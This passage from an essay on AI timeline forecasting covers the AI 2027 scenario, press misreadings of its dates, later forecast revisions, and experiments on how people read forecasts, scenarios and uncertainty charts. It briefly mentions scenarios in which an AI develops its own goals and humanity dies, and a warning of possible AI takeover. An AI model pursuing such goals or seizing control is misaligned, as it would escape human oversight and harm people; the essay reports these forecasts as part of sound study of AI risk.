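The smooth story is still the most likely single combination, at 34%. A crash alone has a 15% chance, and Yitzi's version, in which all three shocks happen, has less than 3%. If the milestone arrives in 2027 without a shock and no earlier than 2030 with one, the most likely combination puts it in 2027, but there is a two-in-three chance that it arrives at least three years later.

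The 66% figure assumes that the shocks are independent. A war over Taiwan would probably crash the stock market as well, and if the shocks tend to arrive together, the chance of at least one is lower, though it can't fall below 30%. Not every shock would matter much, either. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17% or more. The AI Futures Project replied that the computing power behind the largest AI system was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% setback would mean a delay of about six weeks, though the group allowed for a few months and thought a full recession might matter more.

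Lifland described a version of the same problem on AXRP, with smaller numbers. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who considers one month at a time will always leave it out. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, however, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%. Lifland thought in hindsight that the team should probably have put more strange events into the story, though each one would be unlikely and critics could point to it. The story already contained unlikely details, such as the specific goals its AI develops, to which Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

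A modal story can still be useful, since any detailed alternative is even less likely. But its date is a poor guide to when the milestone will arrive, because most surprises in a long technical project add time and few save as much.

### Whether the title was to blame

Lifland told AXRP that the name *AI 2027* helped focus readers on dates more than the team had expected. He thought this was partly good, because many readers came to see that AGI could arrive soon. Others fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median.

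Some critics had disliked the title from the start. One, who shared the team's fears about AI, thought it would attract attention in the short term, but that if 2027 passed quietly, both the team and other people worried about AI would lose credibility. Another felt that it relied on hype. Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have changed the name if the first critic had objected before publication. The team had voted on the title, and his own favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like". In hindsight he thought that only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better, and the web address proposed for that one also contained the year.

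Defenders replied that no other name would have attracted as many readers. They also argued that if AI has obviously changed the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and that if it hasn't, "AI 2029" would have fared no better. That is a fair answer to the worry about embarrassment, but not to the worry about misreading, because naming the scenario after its authors' median would also have reduced a wide distribution to one year. Dropping the year would have helped more, though the chapters would still have carried dates, and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been an odd name for a text with only a few paragraphs describing superintelligence.

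### The reports of January 2026

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events seemed to be moving somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. On 22 November the team added a note to the scenario's front page explaining that 2027 had been its mode and its medians were later. At the end of December the team released a new forecasting model, and newspapers covered the story.

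The Guardian's report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was among the more careful. It noted that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. But it then compared that guess with the new model's output, saying that AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. Both articles quoted Kokotajlo's remark that his timelines had already been longer than 2027, so an attentive reader could have doubted the comparison.

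Other outlets dropped the qualification altogether. The business magazine Inc reported in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives that December, and people die in 2030 in only one of the two endings. Inc merged two milestones and mistook a possibility for a prediction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end.

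*Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, a Croatian report from Bug.hr, also claims in its headline that Kokotajlo predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027. It quotes two of the same experts as the Guardian. One of them, Malcolm Murray, had told the Guardian that many other people were pushing back their timelines as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. The Croatian report presents this unevenness as the main reason Kokotajlo changed his mind.

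The AI Futures Project published a correction that sorted the mistakes into three kinds. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians, or with the new model's output when every setting was at its median. Several also presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the project's website showed Lifland's settings by default and labelled them as his. The group conceded that the second mistake was easy to make, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

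A fair comparison is between each statistic and its own earlier value. The modal years for early 2026 come from Lifland's interview with AXRP, and the medians come from the correction.

| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modal year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | End of 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | Start of 2035 |

The forecasts had moved later, and the three-year delay reported by The Independent was close to the true change in the medians. Comparing Kokotajlo's old mode with Lifland's new median, however, would give a delay of eight years, although the table shows that neither man had moved his median by more than about four. The reports also gave little sense of how much probability remained on early dates. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

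Journalists and the authors seem about equally responsible for the confusion. Journalists could have found the footnote and the label on the website, and nothing in the scenario supports Inc's version. But the authors put their mode in the title and their medians in the small print, then released a model that output a different statistic under another author's settings.

Readers can make a similar mistake by subtracting one published date from another. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about three years before his median for AGI, but he expected the step between them to take about 15 months. Both can be true, as an invented example with three equally likely futures shows: the coder arrives in 2028 and AGI in 2029, the coder in 2032 and AGI in 2040, or the coder in 2035 and AGI in 2036. The median dates are 2032 and 2036, four years apart, but the median gap is one year.

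### The forecasts move earlier again

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of its takeoff become 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 instead of January 2027 and end in mid-2029 instead of December 2027. They also expected slower growth in computing power and staff to slow the pace. With more data, they later raised their estimate of the pace, which shortened the delay. Nobody can confuse a mode with a median when comparing events with one fixed story, but the method assumes that the real order of events resembles the fictional one.

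In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its median forecasts earlier. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo now estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

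The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates only slightly, but it also admitted that the forecasts had never made clear whether they allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some of the authors had explicitly assumed that this wouldn't happen, while the supporting documents implied the opposite. Two authors could therefore have published different years partly because one allowed for a slowdown and the other didn't.

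In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which they calculated was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

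According to the post's subtitle, the intelligence explosion looks set for 2027 "After All". The original title used the same year, but its meaning has changed. In April 2025, 2027 was the most likely year, with a probability well under 50%. Now it is the year in which the authors think a particular milestone will probably arrive.

Nine days later Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported for the military news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". That is the early end of a range. A reader who remembered 2034 from January's newspapers would think the forecast had moved seven years earlier. Much of the change was real, but some of the apparent change comes from comparing the earliest plausible date with a model's middle one.

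Reporters don't always misread a year in a title. When the group published *AI 2040*, Axios' *First look* (2026) described it from the start as a proposal. It helped that the group was plainly asking for something, which made the date harder to mistake for a prediction.

### How the question moves the date

A forecaster's answer also depends on how the question is asked. Surveys usually ask either a fixed-year question, such as how likely a milestone is by 2034, or a fixed-probability question, such as by what year the milestone will have a 50% chance of having arrived. Someone with a complete probability distribution in mind would give consistent answers to both, but most people have to construct an answer on the spot.

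In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Subjective experience is different from capability, but capability surveys involve the same choice of wording. Each person was either given years and asked for probabilities, or given probabilities and asked for years. Researchers who were given years put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, at the median. The median answers from researchers who were given probabilities were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. The median probability for 2100 was therefore 70% or 90%, depending on the wording.

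Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a smooth distribution to each person's answers and compared the medians, finding no significant difference between the two wordings. The raw gap at 2100 may have arisen because people who saw fixed probabilities couldn't answer "never" and had to name some year for 90%. So this survey gives little reason to think that the wording changes the median of a forecast, and more reason to distrust the far end. The wording may have had larger effects in earlier surveys, and one null result on an unusual topic doesn't rule out such effects in capability forecasts.

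The choice between median and mean can matter more than the wording of the question. For the 50% question, the AI researchers' median year was 2050, but their mean was 2101 because some of them named very distant years. The public's median was also 2050, but its mean was 2179. A headline writer could truthfully report either that the two groups agree or that they differ by 78 years.

The largest known gap between forecast years comes from how the milestone is defined. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for AI that can do every task better than people and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people could in principle do every job, and it is hard to see why full automation should take so much longer. Some respondents may have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, and others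 may have found whole occupations harder to imagine without people. A journalist who asked the same researchers when AI would "match humans" could have printed either year.

The newest comparable result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in spring 2026. Its milestone is also defined by occupations, but requires less than full automation. The conditional median of 2050 is close to the older date for tasks. But the panel answered only one wording of the question, so the result can't show whether the gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations has closed.

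Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) goes too far in concluding from the gap that most debates about AGI dates are really about definitions. The institute's experts all answered the same carefully worded question, and the result still spanned decades, so a large source of disagreement remains even when the definition is shared.

Even one person's record can combine answers to different questions. The AI Futures Project has graphed Kokotajlo's AGI medians since 2018. In 2018 he gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, which the group converted into a median of about 2070. In early 2020 he raised the chance to 40%, and the median became 2050. A 10-point rise in his probability for 2040 thus appears on the graph as a 20-year drop in his median. The next point, 2030, comes from a remark in November 2020 about a "point of no return", and a later one comes from an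 estimate of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. The group's notes give the source of each point, but anyone who sees only the line will take it for answers to one question.

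## What experiments show about readers of forecasts

Mistakes about dates matter most if the date changes what people believe or want governments to do. Researchers can test this by randomly giving people different forecasts and comparing their answers. They can also give everyone the same forecast but draw or word it differently for each group. Any difference in the answers is then a framing effect, a change in answers or beliefs caused by how the same information is presented.

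### Whether an earlier date worries people more

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, Menon and Zhang (2025) surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The texts gave the arrival year as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. They also rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about job loss, and their support for policies such as job retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

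Earlier dates generally didn't increase worry about job loss or support for any of these policies. Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a text and found that they were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the increase was modest, and 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss by itself.

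Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. A reader who dismisses a forecast has no reason to worry about it, so this could explain why the near dates had so little effect. But they acknowledge that the experiment didn't test credibility. It is also odd for people to worry about 2060, because anyone over 30 in 2024 will be over 65 by then and probably close to retirement.

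Another possibility is that people learned nothing new from the near dates. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that the American public expected AGI within five years, sooner than prediction markets and experts did. Someone who already believes this has little reason to be alarmed by 2026 or 2030. But that makes the result for 2060 even harder to explain, since a date later than people expected should reassure them.

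The difference between the dates could also be chance. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 610 people. Suppose all three texts raised worry by the same small amount, a tenth of a standard deviation. Each comparison with the control group would then have roughly a 40% chance of reaching statistical significance, so we should expect about one of the three to reach it, at random. Pooling the three groups that read a text would raise the chance to nearly 60%. This explanation fits both results without assuming anything special about 2060, so it seems the most likely of the three. A follow-up could test the credibility explanation by asking people how likely they found the forecast.

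A 34-year difference in the forecast had no detectable effect on the policies people wanted. The newspapers that misreported the AI Futures Project's dates by a few years in January 2026 probably didn't much change what policies the public wanted either, though they may have damaged the forecasters' reputation. Menon and Zhang connect their result to earlier research in which making a risk feel closer often failed to increase support for policies against it. Still, their participants read one short text almost three years ago, and people who have since seen AI change their own work might respond differently.

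According to SciTechDaily, a University of Zurich study of over 10,000 people in Britain and the United States found little support for some people's fear that dramatic forecasts distract the public from present problems. Participants who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained highly concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

### Stories and statistics

People may respond more to a story than to a date. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

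All the stories raised readers' concern about AI risks. Stories about one victim raised it significantly more, but the difference was only 0.06 on the study's scale. Readers also rated these stories as more vivid. Once the researchers accounted for vividness and for how controllable the risk seemed, the remaining difference was indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that vividness explained the effect. That is plausible, but they randomly assigned the victim and not the vividness, so another quality that often accompanies vividness, such as sadness, could be responsible.

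This experiment offers only weak support for the idea that a scenario like *AI 2027* will move people more than METR's graph. Both versions were prose, so nobody saw a chart, and the researchers measured concern, not beliefs about when anything would happen. Most of the stories came from news reports of past harms. The exception was a hypothetical story about a nerve agent designed by AI, and its single-victim version was the most compelling of all. So a story about the future can at least raise concern, even with an invented victim.

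A story can also make the event it describes seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made little difference to their predictions. Carroll attributed the effect of imagining to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

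This is a problem for anyone who publishes one detailed scenario and labels it as one of many possible futures. Readers may understand the label and still think the story more probable than they otherwise would, even if they find its arguments weak. But the effect may not extend to everything in the story. In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ significantly. If AI scenarios work the same way, they might raise readers' expectations of superintelligence without changing their predictions of next year's benchmark scores.

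### One scenario against several

An obvious way to make people less sure of their forecasts is to add a second scenario that goes differently. Two early experiments tested this and reached opposite conclusions. In Schoemaker (1993), *Multiple scenario development*, business students forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share, and they gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People tend to find a detailed chain of events more believable than they should, which helps them take seriously a future they would otherwise have ignored.

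Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast a quantity over the next fifty years, such as the world's population or the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario made the students more confident in their forecasts, and two conflicting scenarios didn't make them less confident than one.

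Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and that Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The experiments also emphasised different measures. Someone can consider a wider range of outcomes possible and also feel surer of their central forecast, because they now have a story to support it, so both results could be right. A study of AI forecasts would need to measure both the range of outcomes readers consider possible and their confidence in the central forecast.

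Phadnis and colleagues then tested scenarios on people whose advice would inform real decisions. In day-long workshops for American transport agencies, executives, planners and other experts assessed investments such as highways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert worked through one scenario in the morning and heard about the others in the afternoon. At a port's workshop, 70% of the experts' individual judgements had changed in some way by the end, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. A workshop at a state transport department also produced many individual changes and no clear overall shift in confidence.

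In the morning sessions at the port, each expert considered a single scenario. Experts who were certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as the rest. When the investment was useful in an expert's scenario, 63% of the judgements that changed became more favourable, and when it was wasteful, 69% became less favourable. The choice of scenario therefore influenced the advice, which is a reason for agencies to plan around more than one.

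Seeing several scenarios also affected which plans experts preferred. In a third workshop, 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and various more flexible arrangements. Support for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while support for one of the flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effects. Even so, this is the best evidence here that plural framing can affect decisions, and the experts did not become less confident.

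Reading a best-case and a worst-case scenario can also make people's forecasts less accurate. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for six products and asked them to forecast the next week. The figures varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always close to 125. Students who saw only the figures missed by an average of 16.9 units. Those who also read the two scenarios missed by an average of 24.3 units if the scenarios were mild and 23.4 if they were strong. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Across all the groups, 402 of 408 answers implied too little variation in sales.

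Goodwin and colleagues think the students favoured whichever scenario matched the latest figure and discounted the other. After an unusually good week, the optimistic scenario seemed to confirm a rise that was only noise. Readers of a fast and a slow AI scenario might likewise lean towards the fast one after an impressive model release and the slow one after a disappointing release. This tendency would do less harm to AI forecasts, though, because AI measures have a strong upward trend, and forecasters who gave extra weight to recent progress have lately done well.

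*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* found that people who saw a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts based on the first and were more confident in them. Printing a slow AI scenario beside a fast one could therefore make the fast one seem even faster.

Asking readers to assign a probability to every outcome doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2019) expected that it would, but in ten studies where people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, it usually increased overconfidence, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed.

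### Charts with one line or many

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many public health charts showed forecasts from several research groups on the same axes. These charts resemble a chart of AI trajectories more closely than written scenarios do. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, ran three experiments on such charts with 1,299 participants. In the first, 200 people saw real forecasts of American deaths for the following two weeks, drawn as a single median line, as two to 15 separate lines, or as a 95% interval. They rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same. Deaths actually fell by 32%.

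The table compares some of the charts with the 95% interval. Padilla and colleagues scored each prediction as 1 for a rise, 0 for no change and −1 for a fall, so a more negative number means more people correctly expected a fall.

| Chart | Difference in trust | Difference in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Median line | −10.5 | 0.00 |
| Two forecasts | −35.9 | −0.12 |
| Four forecasts | −25.3 | +0.05 |
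| Five forecasts | −26.4 | −0.68 |
| Nine forecasts | −19.5 | −0.54 |
| Fifteen forecasts | −18.6 | −0.49 |

People trusted the interval chart most and the single-line chart second, but these were among the worst charts for predicting what happened. Trust in the charts with several lines rose with the number of lines and levelled off somewhere between six and nine. The chart with two lines scored low on trust and confused people. In the second experiment, 49 of the 99 people who saw two lines said they were unsure what would happen, compared with six of those who saw the median line.

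The accuracy results are weaker than they look because both experiments used forecasts for the same fortnight, so they contain only one outcome. If deaths had risen, the charts that led people to expect a fall would have looked like the worst ones. The large jump between four and five lines also suggests that which forecasts a chart includes matters more than how many. *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (2024) supports this with five different forecast cases. On average, people predicted best when similar forecasts were grouped and the chart showed one chosen at random from each group. No method was best on all 14 measures, which included trust, mental effort and surprise at the outcome.

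People can trust a chart without understanding it. In the third experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 800 people the same interval but labelled it as 25%, 50%, 95% or 99%. Average trust was 51, 53, 70 and 67 respectively. The label affected trust, but people trusted the interval almost as much at 25% as at 50%, even though the 25% label meant it was half as likely to contain the truth. Trust also doesn't guarantee that a chart will persuade people. Padilla and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Müller in which people who saw many lines adjusted their own estimates less towards the forecasts than people who saw a single line or an interval. That may be the right response when the forecasts disagree, but it's a drawback for a forecaster who wants to change people's minds.

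*Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 500 people each, on how readers combine forecast lines on a chart. Many tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others picked one and ignored the rest. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed. Averaging AI forecasts could be as misleading as picking one. If one forecaster expects AGI around 2030 because AI will speed up its own development, and another expects it around 2060 because it won't, the average is 2045, a date neither thinks likely.

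A chart's vertical axis can affect readers more than the number of forecast lines. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, tested 34 charts of COVID-19 deaths on 2,549 people. Charts of total deaths so far, which can never fall, consistently made people feel more at risk, while charts of weekly deaths had mixed effects. In the first experiment, charts with six forecasts and charts with none both raised perceived risk by 0.13 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.03 for a 50% interval. Redrawing an AI chart with five lines instead of one may therefore change readers' impressions less than switching from a logarithmic axis to an ordinary one.

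These experiments showed people all the lines, but news readers have to look for a second forecast. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues asked 192 people to decide whether to shut off a power line before a windstorm. They saw one wind speed forecast and could add up to 19 more. When the extra forecasts were free, people typically looked at five or six, and the order did not affect their decisions. When each one cost a cent, many people decided after the first forecast, and they made worse decisions if it was extreme. Publishing several AI forecasts may do little good if most people see only the one in the headline.

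### Cones and tracks

A forecaster can also summarise many possible paths as a shaded region. The US National Hurricane Center does this with its "cone of uncertainty", which starts at the storm's current position and widens along its expected path. The centre of the storm has about a 66% chance of staying inside the cone. The cone does not show the storm's size.

In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (2017), Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr showed 179 students either the cone or a set of separate possible tracks. Of those who saw the cone, 70% said it showed the storm growing, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. The cone group also predicted a larger and stronger storm. They mistook the most noticeable feature of the picture for a property of the storm, much as many readers of METR's graph mistake its hours for the time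 an AI can work unaided.

The separate tracks caused a different mistake. In the second experiment, 43 students chose which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the middle of the forecast. Students chose it 99.7% of the time when one of the tracks ran through it, but 64% of the time when a track ran through the other rig instead. A third experiment with 35 students found a similar drop. The tracks were only a sample of possible paths, so a rig between two of them could be in more danger than one directly under an outlying track.

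A chart of AI trajectories could mislead in the same way. If one line reached a milestone in 2027 and another reached it in 2031, readers might think 2027 more likely than 2029, even though the gap only reflects which lines the forecaster chose to draw. A shaded band can also mislead, since readers may take its upper edge for a forecast. Australia's COVID-19 forecasters therefore drew several randomly chosen trajectories on top of the band. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* calls the change surprisingly useful, based on conversations with officials rather than a formal test.

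### What carries over to AI

Neither Menon and Zhang nor the vividness study showed anyone several AI trajectories, so the case for or against showing them relies on these experiments from other fields. The mistakes people make in reading charts probably carry over to AI forecasts, because a line attracts attention whatever it represents, and people can average two AI curves by eye as easily as two curves of COVID-19 deaths.

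The findings about accuracy are much harder to apply to AI forecasts. Padilla and colleagues could check people's predictions against the number of deaths two weeks later, and people in the power-line experiment saw the outcome after every decision. Hurricane forecasters can use records of past storms to work out how wide a 66% cone should be. There is no comparable record of past AGI arrivals, so forecasters can't measure how wide a 66% band should be, and readers can't learn from experience which forecasters to trust.

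AI forecasts also lack agreed units. All the lines on a chart of COVID-19 death forecasts show the same quantity, so the distance between them shows how much the forecasters disagree. AI forecasters may predict a time horizon, an index score or the date of a loosely defined milestone. Surveys of experts have found that the wording of the milestone can change the predicted date by decades. Putting such forecasts on one chart requires converting them to a common measure, which adds assumptions that readers can't see. Many AI forecasts also start from the same METR data, so six lines that agree may provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

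Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing short-range forecasts. They could randomly assign people to see one forecast, several forecasts or an interval for METR's longest measured time horizon six months ahead, then ask for a prediction and a decision, such as how much a company should spend on preparing. Repeating this as new measurements came in would supply both the feedback and the common unit. For a milestone that may be decades away, researchers could still test whether people understood the chart, changed their estimates or chose a more flexible plan, but they couldn't tell whose predictions were better until the milestone was reached.

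## How forecasts influence the development they describe

A forecast can change the likelihood of what it describes if enough people act on it. A forecast that does this is called performative. It can be self-fulfilling, as when a rumour that a sound bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw so much money that it does fail. It can also be self-defeating, as when a warning that a dam will burst leads engineers to repair it.

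Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points of published probability attract enough investment to add 5 points to that chance. Publishing 20% raises the true chance to 30%. Only a forecast of 40% is still right after publication, because 20 plus half of 40 is 40. Now suppose an accident has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points of published probability prompt precautions that remove 5. Publishing 60% lowers the true chance to 30%, and 40% is again the only forecast that stays right. Someone who saw only the 40% forecast and the outcome couldn't tell whether the forecast had made the event more likely, less likely or neither.

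### Moore's law

Sociologists who study expectations argue that a forecast can fulfil itself. As Barkett (2026) summarises their account in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a promise about a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that influenced the development it described. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. To shrink its components, a chipmaker needs new optical equipment, materials and design software from other companies, all of which must invest years in advance. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that set out what each part of the supply chain had to achieve and when. This let a supplier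 spend heavily on a machine that would be useless unless everyone else kept to the schedule. Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew that it would fall behind its competitors if it progressed more slowly than the law predicted.

The expectation also reduced support for other routes. IBM gave up most of its work on superconducting computers in 1983, partly because silicon chips were improving so fast that superconducting machines would have had little advantage by the time they were ready. That may well have been the right decision, so a forecast can narrow the options without making anyone worse off.

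But the trend had lasted for more than 20 years before the first roadmap, so the roadmaps can't have caused all of it. Expectations also couldn't overcome physical limits. Intel once expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz by about 2011, but overheating kept them below half that speed. Moore's law probably helped companies coordinate on something that was already feasible and profitable. This history also fits Allan Dafoe's explanation of such trends, that competition forces everyone to keep up, since each company could use the law to estimate how fast its rivals were likely to move.

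### Whether AI forecasts narrow the future

Barkett argues that a confident vision of AGI makes other futures harder to imagine, including ones with a different pace or different institutions in charge. Applied to linear forecasts, the argument has four premises:

1. People who control money, talent or policy believe the forecast.
2. They act on it.
3. Their actions favour the route that the forecast describes.
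4. Other routes lose support as a result.

Specialists do change their minds, though not always because of a forecast. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, many people reconsidered their timelines in November 2026 after METR reported on the pace of research at Anthropic. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano began to warn of a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months. A measurement by outsiders they trusted persuaded these people, and thezvi complains that the companies' own statements should have done so months earlier. The earlier arrival dates that Menon and Zhang tested had little effect on the public.

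There is also good evidence that people act on expectations about AI, but it is hard to separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the technology. OpenAI's investors had read predictions of AGI, but they had also seen the company's products and revenue. Good results can cause both optimistic forecasts and investment, so the two could rise together even if no investor had read a forecast. Forecasts could also influence later forecasts through revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* considers the revenue of AI companies as a way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Some customers presumably buy AI systems because they expect rapid improvement, so current forecasts may slightly raise the revenue that later forecasters treat as evidence.

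Whether people's responses to a forecast make the forecast path more likely depends on who is acting. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces other companies to race. But expectations of fast progress have also led people to try to slow it. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for the ability to pace AI development. OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, said it believed AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. That September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by the head of Anthropic, Amodei (2026), called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. One of its two reasons was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer.

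These proposals mostly address speed, so they keep the assumption of a single route. The critics' argument is strongest against that assumption.

The claim that other routes lose support has the least evidence. AI research had already become less varied by 2020, before forecasts of imminent AGI were prominent, so those forecasts can't explain the early narrowing. Funding one approach also doesn't always reduce funding for another, because excitement about AI has increased the total. Showing that a forecast did harm would require a case like IBM's, in which a funder dropped a promising alternative because it expected the main route to win. Governments and companies have also delayed or abandoned other technologies that once looked inevitable. Historians probably undercount these decisions, because a technology that nobody deployed is hard to study.

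### Three studies of how people write about AI's future

Much of the academic support for the argument comes from close readings of influential texts. Barkett compared two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000). He used critical discourse analysis, which examines how word choice, structure and omissions present a situation and whose authority they support.

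He found the same four moves in both essays. Both writers distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then describes a doubled human lifespan. Both essays present AGI as the next step in human history. Altman, for example, reduces decades of competing research and investment to the words "deep learning worked". Both essays mention risks, but the risks don't change the optimistic conclusion. Both also describe a future that seems to need companies like Altman's and Amodei's, while saying almost nothing about competitors, investors or revenue.

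Barkett thinks this similarity reflects the two companies' shared position, because competitors with such different leaders had reason to sound different. He accepts that imitation and shared commercial pressures may explain part of it. It is hard to say how much from only two essays, which were chosen because they were prominent and comparable.

Amodei's later writing is a partial test of Barkett's claim that alternatives disappear from such texts. In January 2026, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he also called the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. He now treats the pace and safety of development as open to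 choice, but still seems to treat the arrival of very powerful general systems as more or less fixed. Barkett's claim therefore holds for the direction of development but not for its pace.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines statements and documents from leading promoters of AGI and sorts them by the kind of uncertainty they involve, such as what AGI means, when it will arrive and who will govern it. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" lasts much longer because it promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check that promise in the present, whereas people can check whether a narrowly defined product such as insulin works. Vagueness also helps to raise money, since investors with different hopes can all back the same promise.

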